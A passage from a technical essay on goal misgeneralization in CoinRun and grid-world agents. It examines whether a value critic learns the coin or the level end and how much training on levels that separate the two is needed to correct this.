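
Most of these criticisms don't apply to the test with 950 measurements. Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on versions of the Procgen game and read the critic's output directly instead of choosing features first. The third criticism still applies, because an unchanged output could mean either that the network failed to detect the coin or that the critic gave it little weight. A level without a coin is also unfamiliar to the critic in any version of the game, which no experiment on ordinary critics can avoid.

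### Later evidence from policies

The closest later CoinRun experiment studied a policy rather than a critic. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ordinary levels, then let it ask an expert agent for help on levels where the coin had been moved. When the agent was set to ask for help if it was uncertain about its next action, it asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

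Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate program on the altered levels to decide when to request help. Given the game image, the program requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. Given only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer, it requested help 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. They inferred that this layer doesn't represent the coin.

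The program may have learned that asking near ledges worked well enough, so its behaviour doesn't prove that the information was missing. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same layer would be a more direct test. If a layer shared by the policy and the critic contains no information about the coin, the critic's output can't respond to the coin either. A network could still detect the coin in a middle layer, as Hilton and colleagues' did, and lose that information in a later one.

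### How both results could be right

Both results make sense if the critic's network detects the coin but gives it little weight in the output. The false coin raised the output by only 0.3 points, which could easily disappear in Langosco and colleagues' averages. Finding a feature doesn't reveal its weight, a problem that also arises in research on sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding features inside a network). *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that how a feature varies with behaviour generally doesn't determine the effect of changing it.

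But the two critics may differ because they had different networks, training times and versions of the game. Alternatively, the coin feature may work only in familiar surroundings. The false coin, like every real coin in training, was beside a wall. A critic could respond strongly to a coin beside a wall and hardly at all to one in the open, much like the coin-and-end critic described earlier.

Researchers could test these explanations by editing recorded frames. They would delete the coin from frames where it is next to the end wall, add a coin to frames without a wall, and record the coin feature's activity and the critic's output. Hilton and colleagues have published their network's weights, so researchers could first test that critic, which is already known to have a coin feature, and then test one trained the way Langosco and colleagues trained theirs.

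| Explanation | Coin feature when the coin is in the open | Output when the coin beside the wall disappears | Output when a coin appears in the open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has little weight | Active | Falls slightly | Rises slightly |
| The coin counts only beside a wall | Weak or inactive | Falls more | Hardly changes |
| The network has no coin feature | None to measure | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

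Comparing two versions of the same frame would be much more sensitive than comparing averages over different levels, because everything else in the image would stay the same. It would also keep the policy out of the measurement, whereas removing a feature from a shared layer and letting the agent play on can change both the critic and the policy. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, removing one neuron from a Pong agent lowered its score from 19.4 to 7.4, although the neuron carried information mainly about value and almost none about which action to take.

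A useful second step would be to remove the coin feature from the network on the same frames, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws. A large fall in the critic's output would show that it depends on the feature, but a small fall would be harder to interpret because the network might detect coins in other ways. Hilton and colleagues never made their agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. Deleting the coin from the image avoids this problem because it removes the input to every coin detector.

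## How much separation of coin and level end training needs

When the coin is always at the end of the level, the coin and the level end predict reward equally well, no matter how long the critic trains. If some levels have the coin somewhere else, a critic that relies on the level end makes errors on them, and training to reduce those errors favors the coin. Even a tiny share of such levels makes the coin the only feature that predicts every reward. But rare errors add little to the total loss, so training may stop long before the critic has corrected them.

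### A linear critic with a few separating levels

The critic with two weights shows the difference between identifying the right feature and learning it in time. Suppose both features now have a strength of 1, so the critic's output is the sum of the weights of whichever features are present. Each level contributes one state to the training data, and the separation rate α is the share of levels that are separating levels:

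| Share of states | Features present | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − α | Coin and level end | 10 |
| α/2 | Coin only | 10 |
| α/2 | Level end only | 0 |

When α = 0, every pair of weights that adds up to 10 fits the data perfectly. If α is above 0, whether it is 50% or one in a million, only (10, 0) fits perfectly, so the data identify the coin as the right feature.

The time that gradient descent takes to find this pair depends heavily on α. Let e_c = w_c − 10 and e_e = w_e be the errors in the two weights. The average squared error is

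(1 − α)(e_c + e_e)² + (α/2)(e_c² + e_e²)

The sum e_c + e_e is the critic's error when both features are present, and the difference e_c − e_e measures how wrongly it divides the credit between them. Gradient descent reduces these two quantities independently. With a learning rate of η, each update multiplies them by

sum: 1 − η(2 − 3α/2)

difference: 1 − ηα/2

At a separation rate of 2%, the sum shrinks at a rate of 1.97 and the difference at a rate of 0.01. The critic therefore corrects its division of the credit about 200 times more slowly than it corrects the total. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.05, training goes as follows:

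| Updates | Coin weight | Level-end weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| 50 | 5.10 | 4.85 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 6.97 | 3.03 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 8.16 | 1.84 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 9.59 | 0.41 | 0.003 |

Within 50 updates, the critic's squared error falls by more than 99%, and its weights are close to (5, 5), the even split that training on ordinary levels alone would produce. The critic needs thousands more updates to approach (10, 0). If training stopped after 50, it would output nearly 5 for an end wall without a coin, even though its training data rule that answer out.

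The figures also depend on the optimizer. Adam takes larger steps when recent gradients have been small, which could shorten the slow phase unless random variation in the returns keeps the gradients large.

Deep networks show a similar delay. *Complexity Matters* (2024) measured how quickly classifiers learned a true feature when a misleading one was also present. They learned it more slowly when the misleading feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label, and there was some delay even when the two features were almost equally complex. The slower networks also did worse on datasets of limited size. Separate groups of neurons learned the two features, and the group that had learned the misleading one kept it. Unlike the linear critic, a deep critic might therefore never completely lose its response to the level end.

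### How many separating examples are enough

The description-length rule that Marty and colleagues use gives a similar answer. It adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to encode its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a coin critic takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a level-end critic, and that the level-end critic needs 4 extra bits for each separating example. At α = 2%, using the coin saves an average of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 bits per example, so the coin critic becomes the better choice after 2,000 / 0.08 = 25,000 examples. At α = 0 it saves nothing, so no amount of data makes it the better choice.

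Only 500 of those 25,000 examples are separating ones, and the rule requires the same 500 at every separation rate. In both calculations, halving the separation rate doubles the training needed:

| Separation rate | Updates for the linear critic to halve its error in dividing the credit | Examples needed under the description-length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 280 | 5,000 |
| 2% | about 1,400 | 25,000 |
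| 1% | about 2,800 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | about 28,000 | 500,000 |
| 0 | never | never |

These numbers are not estimates for CoinRun. Nobody has measured the 2,000-bit gap, and the 4 bits depend on how much returns vary. If returns have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, an error of 10 points adds about 4 bits. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the same error adds about 72 bits, and 28 separating examples would be enough to close the gap.

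Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a related rule for policies. A policy's regret is the difference between the best possible average return and its own. In their theory, an idealized learner starts with simple policies and switches to a more complex policy with lower regret when the number of episodes n reaches the point where

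n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

In a mix of ordinary and separating levels, a policy that ignores displaced goals has extra regret proportional to the separation rate α. A lower α therefore delays the switch in this theory too.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that searched a small grid for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. At first the policy moved up and left with equal probability. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each switch, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity of the policy rose. The theory hasn't been proved for gradient descent, and these agents had no critic.

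### Displaced coins and displaced cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place. When it was randomly placed in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, the agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end in tests. Higher rates helped further. 2% was the lowest rate above zero that they tested, so a lower one might also have been enough.

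A randomly placed coin is sometimes in the agent's path, so the researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only on ordinary levels missed the coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that the coin had some influence on its behavior. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. The coin therefore has little or no effect on an ordinary CoinRun policy.

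Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end instead of how often it was displaced. They trained agents with the coin placed randomly in the last part of each level and tested them over 1,000 episodes for each range of positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level. In nearly all its training levels, the coin was only a short distance from the end.

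Short distances were much less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

One possible reason is that a maze agent that heads for the corner is already close to the cheese, so the corner remains useful even when the cheese isn't exactly there. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the end of the level has overshot the coin. The CoinRun image is also centred on the character, so a coin looks much the same anywhere in the level, and what the agent learns near the end can transfer to the middle. No experiment has tested these explanations, but the comparison shows that the distance between the two features can matter as well as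 the separation rate.

Designers also have to know which features to separate. Someone who moves the coin in some training levels already suspects that the agent is using the level end. Shah and colleagues see the need to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variation as a core difficulty with this remedy.

### Lower separation rates in grid worlds

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies much lower separation rates. Its first theorem covers training that may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the separation rate α is at most ε, one such policy pursues the proxy even on separating levels.

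In the proof, this policy loses nothing on ordinary levels, because pursuing the proxy there is also optimal for the true goal. It loses at most 1 on each separating level, so its average loss is at most α. For example, if the best average return is 0.90 and α is 1%, the policy scores at least 0.89. The theorem shows that training could end with this policy, but whether it does depends on inductive bias.

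Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained PPO agents in three grid worlds. In each one, a mouse moved through randomly generated 13-by-13 mazes. The separation rate ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison. The last column shows roughly what rate ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, needed before agents pursued the true goal:

| Grid world | Source of reward | Proxy | Rate needed |
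|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | The top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | A dish, which is in the same square as the cheese on ordinary levels | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collecting keys | 10% |

At lower rates, the agents did well on ordinary levels and were good at reaching the proxy on levels that separated it from the reward. Their poor scores therefore came from pursuing the wrong goal, not from failing to learn to navigate a maze.

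These failed runs included many separating levels. Each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps each, so a run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. At a rate of 1%, agents in Cheese in the Corner therefore trained on about 16,000 separating levels and still pursued the corner.

In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training to 1.5 billion steps. At a separation rate of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower rates, extra training helped less and less.

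Counting the separating levels may explain this pattern:

| Separation rate | Training steps | Separating levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | about 16,000 | Agents pursued the cheese |
| 0.1% | 200 million | about 1,600 | Agents often pursued the dish |
| 0.1% | 1.5 billion | about 12,000 | Agents had gradually stopped pursuing the dish |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion | about 1,200 | Extra training helped little |

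The results fit both calculations above, in which the amount of training needed is inversely proportional to the separation rate. But the longer runs used only three random seeds per setting, so this is weak evidence for an exact relationship.

### Selecting levels by regret

A training method can also raise the separation rate by choosing levels on which the agent has high regret. A policy that pursues the proxy has little regret on ordinary levels and a lot on separating ones, so the method can find separating levels without anyone knowing what the proxy is.

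The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues concerns an ideal version of this method, called minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the policy has the highest average regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. If training gets within ε of the minimum, then on any mix of levels the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible.

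This works because a policy that sees the whole level could play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. The guarantee can be weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, as in CoinRun. It also requires that the adversary can choose levels that separate the coin from the level end, and that the game rewards the true goal on those levels.

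Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent only on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to these levels, such as adding a wall.

In Cheese in the Corner, both methods produced agents that pursued the cheese when the separation rate was 1%, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when a separate program calculated the highest possible return for each level. It was then robust in all three grid worlds at every nonzero rate tested, down to 0.001%.

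Without the program, the methods had to estimate the highest possible return from the agent's best result so far on the level. This estimate can be much too low in Keys and Chests, where agents rarely do well on separating levels by chance. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training there.

When the separation rate is zero, there are no separating levels to select. ACCEL still worked in this case if its random changes could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese.

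Selecting the levels with the lowest return, instead of the highest regret, failed completely. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the selected levels. No policy can earn a reward on such levels, so the agent learns nothing from them.

### Why the thresholds differ

The rules based on complexity suggest that one environment might need more separating levels than another either because its true goal is harder to learn relative to the proxy or because pursuing the proxy loses less reward on each separating level.

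In Cheese in the Corner, the goal is in the same place on every ordinary level, so the agent can ignore the part of its input that shows the cheese. In Cheese on a Dish, the goal moves from level to level, so the agent has to find an object anyway, and cheese should be about as easy to find as a dish. This smaller difference in difficulty fits the lower threshold.

Pursuing the proxy also loses more reward in some environments than in others. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that chooses it over the cheese gets nothing, while a mouse that goes to an empty corner can still come across the cheese later. In Keys and Chests, collecting unnecessary keys mainly delays the reward, and at the discount factor used (0.999), a 20-step detour lowers the value of later rewards by only about 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test either explanation separately.

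They did vary the availability of the proxy. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low separation rates. Extra copies made agents much more likely to pursue the dish.

The linear critic gives a similar result. With six copies of the proxy feature and one of the true feature, gradient descent from zero first gives the proxy six-sevenths of the credit. Relative to the time needed to learn the total, correcting this split also takes about twice as long as it does with one copy of each feature.

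The threshold of about 1% therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish. Likewise, the CoinRun result at 2% might not hold with a smaller coin, a more noticeable end wall or a different image size.

### What the thresholds mean for critics

All these thresholds concern policies. Langosco and colleagues didn't repeat their test of the critic at different separation rates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' PPO agents also had critics, but the reported thresholds come from the agents' returns. Displacing 2% of coins greatly improved a CoinRun policy, but this isn't evidence that 2% is enough for its critic. Researchers could find out how much separation a critic needs by training agents at several rates and applying the frame-editing test described earlier to each critic.

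A critic might need fewer levels with a displaced coin than a policy does. When an agent runs past a displaced coin and earns nothing at the end wall, a critic that predicted 10 there has a large error and can start correcting it immediately. But the policy gets no reward that would teach it to collect the coin unless it sometimes reaches a displaced one by chance.

But a critic might also need more separation, because it can compromise between the two features. In the linear example, a critic that relies entirely on the level end has an average squared error of 100α. Dividing the credit evenly between the features reduces this to 25α, but the critic still assigns a value of 5 to an end wall without a coin. A mouse that has to choose between cheese on its left and a dish on its right can't compromise like this.

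Selecting levels by regret might not solve this problem, because regret measures the policy's performance. Once the policy reliably collects displaced coins, levels that separate the coin from the level end no longer have unusually high regret, so the method stops favouring them even if the critic still partly credits the level end. For a critic, it may be better to select levels where its value predictions are least accurate.

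## Which separated experiences make a critic's reading informative

Suppose a critic trains on thousands of levels with the coin removed. It can learn that reaching the end of a level without a coin earns no reward, but these levels give it no experience of a coin away from the end. How informative its readings are depends on which combinations of coin and level end it has seen, as well as on the number of altered levels.

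### A two-by-two test

An experimenter could take a frame in which the agent is about to touch a coin at the end of a level and make three edited copies: one without the end wall, one without the coin, and one without either. In the table below, each critic outputs 10 when the thing it tracks is present and 0 when it isn't, except for one critic that adds 5 for each object present.

| What the critic tracks | Coin and end | Coin, no end | End, no coin | Neither |
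|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The level end | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The two together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half credit to each | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither of them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The last row describes a critic that estimates the remaining steps from the background, which the edits leave alone.

Several of these critics respond to both objects. One more number helps to tell them apart:

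interaction = V(coin and end) − V(coin only) − V(end only) + V(neither)

It is 0 for a critic that adds separate values for the two objects, such as the half-credit critic. It is 10 for a critic that needs both objects and −10 for a critic that needs only one of them.

Real readings would be less clear-cut. For most of an ordinary level, neither object is in view even though the reward lies ahead, so a critic that tracks the coin might output 9 for the frame with neither object. Its four readings would be 10, 10, 9 and 9, while a critic that tracks the level end would give 10, 9, 10 and 9. These patterns match the table, but the high and low readings differ by only one point, so the experimenter would have to average over many frames.

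The reading could also fall because the edited image looks strange. Deleting something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a crate, would show how much editing alone changes the output. Langosco and colleagues came close to running this test when they compared outputs with and without a coin at several stages of a level, but their critic had trained on neither of the mixed cases.

### Why training needs both mixed cases

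Any rule that depends only on whether the two objects are present has the form

V = b + w_c c + w_e e + w_b ce

where c is 1 if the coin is there and 0 if it isn't, e is the same for the level end, and w_b is a bonus for having both. Suppose the critic already outputs 0 when neither object is there, so b = 0. Ordinary levels then add only that w_c + w_e + w_b = 10.

If the critic learns that a level end without a coin earns nothing, w_e must be 0. This rules out a critic that predicts reward from the level end alone, but w_c + w_b = 10 still allows one that predicts reward only when both objects are present. If the critic instead learns that a coin without the end earns 10, w_c must be 10. This rules out a critic that predicts reward only when both are present, but still allows one that predicts reward when either is.

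| Mixed cases in training | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | The coin, the level end, the two together, either one |
| End without coin earns 0 | The coin, the two together |
| Coin without end earns 10 | The coin, either one |
| Both | The coin |

The two-weight critic discussed earlier has no bonus term, so a single mixed case would determine its weights. A deep network can represent such a term, so one mixed case may not be enough to determine what it has learned.

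The level end is also not the only possible proxy. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed learners that receive data from several environments, each with its own relation between the misleading features and the answer. In their linear model, if the environments don't vary that relation, even unlimited data can fail to identify the right feature. Varying it in one respect may not be enough either. They measure the variety of the environments with a matrix:

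F = Σ (μ_e − μ_f)(μ_e − μ_f)ᵀ

The sum runs over all pairs of environments e and f, and μ_e lists the average values of the misleading features in environment e. If the smallest eigenvalue of F is zero, some combination of misleading features never varies.

Suppose the misleading features are the end wall and the distance travelled. When the agent touches the coin in an ordinary level, both are present, written (1, 1). When it touches a coin near the start, neither is present, written (0, 0). The eigenvalues of F are then 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a critic that adds 3 points for the wall and subtracts 3 for the distance. This critic makes no error in either kind of level, yet its reading would fall by 3 if an experimenter erased the wall. Adding a hundred more environments of the same two kinds would not change this. Adding very short levels, where the agent reaches the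 wall and the coin after travelling hardly any distance, gives a third point at (1, 0). The eigenvalues become 3 and 1, and this critic now makes errors that training can correct.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In one version of their model, when the variation covers every direction, the total data needed doesn't depend on the number of environments, but it falls to a quarter if the differences between them double. They also show, under an unproved assumption about computational hardness, that data can identify the right feature even when no fast algorithm could find it. The theory covers supervised learning with linear features, so it can guide the design of levels for a CoinRun critic but can't guarantee that they will work.

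### The agent has to go there and the game has to pay

Creating the right levels doesn't help if the agent never reaches the relevant states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives a simple example in which the recorded data cover every state but one. The data then do not determine the missing state's value under any policy, including the best one.

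A critic that can generalize from features doesn't need training data from every state, but the feature vectors in its data must span those it will be used on later. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and Huang, 2026) studies how the error in estimating a policy's value depends on this kind of coverage. For the two-weight critic, all ordinary frames have the features (1, 1), and no multiple of (1, 1) gives (0, 1), the features of the end without a coin.

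An agent that runs right collects very uneven amounts of data on the two mixed cases, a coin without an end and an end without a coin. If it misses a displaced coin and reaches the end after 200 steps, it can spend the remaining 800 steps of the episode jumping against the wall. The coin may have been in view for only about 40 steps. One failed level can therefore supply twenty times as many frames of the second case as of the first.

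An agent that has learned to go right still collects some displaced coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right, and it collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels. But the coins collected this way mostly lie in the agent's path, so the critic would learn that a coin on the ground ahead is followed by a reward and that a coin on a high ledge usually isn't.

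The critic learns slowly even from the plentiful frames at the empty end, because PPO's targets there depend on the critic's own estimates. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, if the critic outputs 10 for every frame at the wall and no reward arrives, each one-step error is only −0.01 and the mixed target is about 9.8. Even if the critic fit the targets perfectly in each round, it would need almost 120 rounds to bring its reading below 1. The frames just before time runs out have lower targets, which speeds this up somewhat.

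The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method assumes this, and also assumes that one can train on separating levels once someone has identified them. They note that designers may misspecify rewards in such rare cases. If the game rewarded reaching the end of a level without a coin, the critic would correctly learn to value the end.

Their way of classifying levels also suits policies better than critics, because it depends on whether a policy can lose true reward by pursuing the proxy. If the coin lies halfway along the only path, an agent that runs right touches it anyway and loses nothing, so the level gives the policy no reason to change. The level is still valuable for the critic, because it contains a rewarded step far from the end.

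### Cues that reveal the kind of level

Suppose the designers make the separating levels with a separate program that gives them all a desert background. The critic could learn to track the coin in the desert and the level end everywhere else. It would predict every reward correctly in both kinds of level, but the two-by-two test would give different results for desert frames and other frames.

Marty and colleagues describe the general form of this solution. A learner can use cues in the input x to infer which environment e it comes from, and then apply the rule for that environment:

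p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

In the digit experiments, each environment had its own set of watermark patterns, which networks could memorize. Networks relied most on the shape of the digit at intermediate amounts of data. With less data they relied more on a simple shortcut, and with more data they relied more on memorized watermarks. A larger set of patterns delayed the move to the watermark.

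In CoinRun, a desert background can improve a critic's predictions even though the coin always determines the reward, because the critic predicts what the current policy will earn. If the agent nearly always collects coins in ordinary levels but often misses them in desert levels, the background is informative about value, and more training would strengthen the critic's use of it.

One remedy is to generate every level twice from the same random seed, once with the coin at the end and once with it elsewhere. The same scenery then leads to both outcomes, and only the coin's position differs. The experimenter can check the result by running the two-by-two test on frames from both versions of each level.

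### What on-policy value does to the reading

Suppose a coin lies on a ledge and the policy collects it in 20% of attempts. Ignoring the small discount, the correct value when the coin comes into view is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An experimenter who expected a reading near 10 might see a 2 and conclude that the critic assigns little value to coins, even though it has correctly predicted the agent's expected reward.

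The pattern of readings across all four frames can mislead in the same way. For this policy, a perfectly accurate critic would output 10 for a coin at the end, 2 for the coin in the open and 0 for the other two frames. A critic that responds only when the coin and the end appear together would give similar readings (10, 0, 0, 0).

Reaching the end of a level that has no coin is a cleaner test, because the correct value there is 0 under any policy. The coin must be missing from the level, not just out of view, because an agent that sometimes turns back for a coin it has missed can still earn the reward after reaching the end wall. If it succeeded half the time, and the critic could not tell from the image whether a coin remained, a reading of nearly 5 could be correct.

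A reading near 0 at a level end with no coin shows that the end alone isn't enough to produce a high reading, but the critic might still need both the coin and the end. To rule that out, the experimenter also needs a reading with the coin away from the end. The policy may often fail to collect the coin there, in which case a low reading would be correct. The experimenter can check this by running the policy 100 times from the same state and comparing its average return with the critic's reading. If the policy succeeded 20% of the time, the average would be about 2, with a standard error of 0.4, so a reading of 2 would count as correct. It is better to put the coin directly in the agent's path, where even a policy that ignores coins will nearly always collect it.

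A high reading doesn't show that a state is itself rewarded either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. The middle one has a reward of −1 but a high value, because it leads to a state with a large reward. If a reward function learned from human choices confuses value with reward, the agent can end up staying in the middle state forever. The same distinction applies to a critic's readings. In the game where the agent needs keys to open chests, an accurate critic's output should rise when the agent picks up a useful key, although only opening chests is rewarded. The two-by-two test can show that the output depends on an object, but not whether the object is itself rewarded or only helps the agent reach a reward.

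### Whether the reading still describes the original agent

Levels with displaced coins make a critic's reading informative, but they also train the policy. An agent trained on enough of these levels may start to pursue the coin, and its critic then estimates the value of a different policy. Reading that critic would not show what the ordinary CoinRun critic had learned.

This objection is correct about the original critic, and more training can't change that. It is weaker if the aim is to produce a critic whose readings people can rely on, because the retrained agent is then the one that matters. The change in the agent's policy even helps, because once it collects 90% of displaced coins, the correct reading for a coin in the open is about 9, which is much easier to tell apart from 0.

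An experimenter could also freeze the policy, let it play separated levels and fit a critic to the returns. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is easier than finding a better policy, because estimating the value of a fixed policy requires data only about the states that policy visits. The frozen policy's own games provide this data. The experimenter would need to fit a separate copy of the network, because changing the shared layers would change the policy.

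Refitting the critic with the policy frozen still replaces the original critic. With enough data, the new critic approaches the policy's true values no matter what the old one had learned, so it is mainly useful for checking the old critic's outputs. If the old critic outputs 10 at the end of a level where there is no coin, and the refitted one outputs 0, the old critic was wrong there. How quickly the old critic's outputs become accurate during refitting, compared with those of a newly initialized critic, might also indicate how much weight it already gave the coin, but nobody appears to have tried this on a CoinRun critic.

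### Comparing critics that fit equally well

Another approach is to look for several critics that fit the ordinary levels equally well, rather than asking which rule a single critic has learned. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that do well in training and deferring to people wherever the functions disagree. They note that requiring unanimous agreement can make a system too cautious, and that averaging the functions makes the result depend on the weight each starts with.

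Training several networks with different random seeds may not produce the disagreement, because they can share the same bias. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for classifiers that creates it deliberately. The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which learns to give the right answers on the training data. It also trains the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled examples in which the features do not coincide. It uses independence because rewarding disagreement alone could produce a head that relies on the same feature as another but gives the opposite answer. A person then labels the examples on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the most accurate head.

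Lee and colleagues tested this on the waterbird and landbird task described earlier, using training images in which the background always matched the type of bird. Their method's lowest group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for two independently trained networks with the same selection step. In a test with pairs of joined images, one label was enough to choose the better head.

For a critic, the labels would be returns, and each head would output a value. These values would have to be limited to between 0 and 10, since they could otherwise always be pushed further apart. One label might not be enough. A return of 0 at an empty level end eliminates the level end and the rule that either object is enough. A second observation, of a coin away from the end, is then needed to tell whether the coin alone is enough or both objects are required. The method therefore needs frames of both mixed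 cases, but observed rewards for only a few of them.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that such methods depend heavily on the unlabelled examples. Lee and colleagues' method worked best when the true and misleading features agreed in half of these examples, while a rival method that maximizes disagreement worked best when they never agreed. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mixture moved away from the best one. Switching from the best combination of network and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two heads didn't meaningfully help. If none of the heads has found the right rule, labels can't recover it. Diversification thus reduces the number of rewards that someone has to observe, but inductive bias still affects which rules the heads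 find.

### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied a related idea to CoinRun with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than the program that always moved right.

The ACE agent also explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward information, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from ordinary levels and produced two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

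| Agent | Displaced coins collected |
|---|---|
| Program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

The person only had to look at an example image for each hypothesis and pick the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. In one level, it turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall.

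The improvement is encouraging but moderate, because the final agent still failed to collect the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The developers also had a commercial interest in the result, since Armstrong and another researcher, Rebecca Gorman, co-founded Aligned AI, the company behind ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, so the paper doesn't give outsiders enough detail to reproduce it. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI* that a patent was pending and that the company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million.

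ACE also differs from a critic's reading because its hypotheses are about which situations earn a reward, regardless of how well the agent plays. A coin on a ledge that the agent reaches 20% of the time has a value of about 2, but touching it always earns the full reward. Estimating rewards therefore avoids the ambiguity of on-policy value. However, the paper's percentages describe how a retrained policy behaves, and the paper reports no values from the agent's critic.
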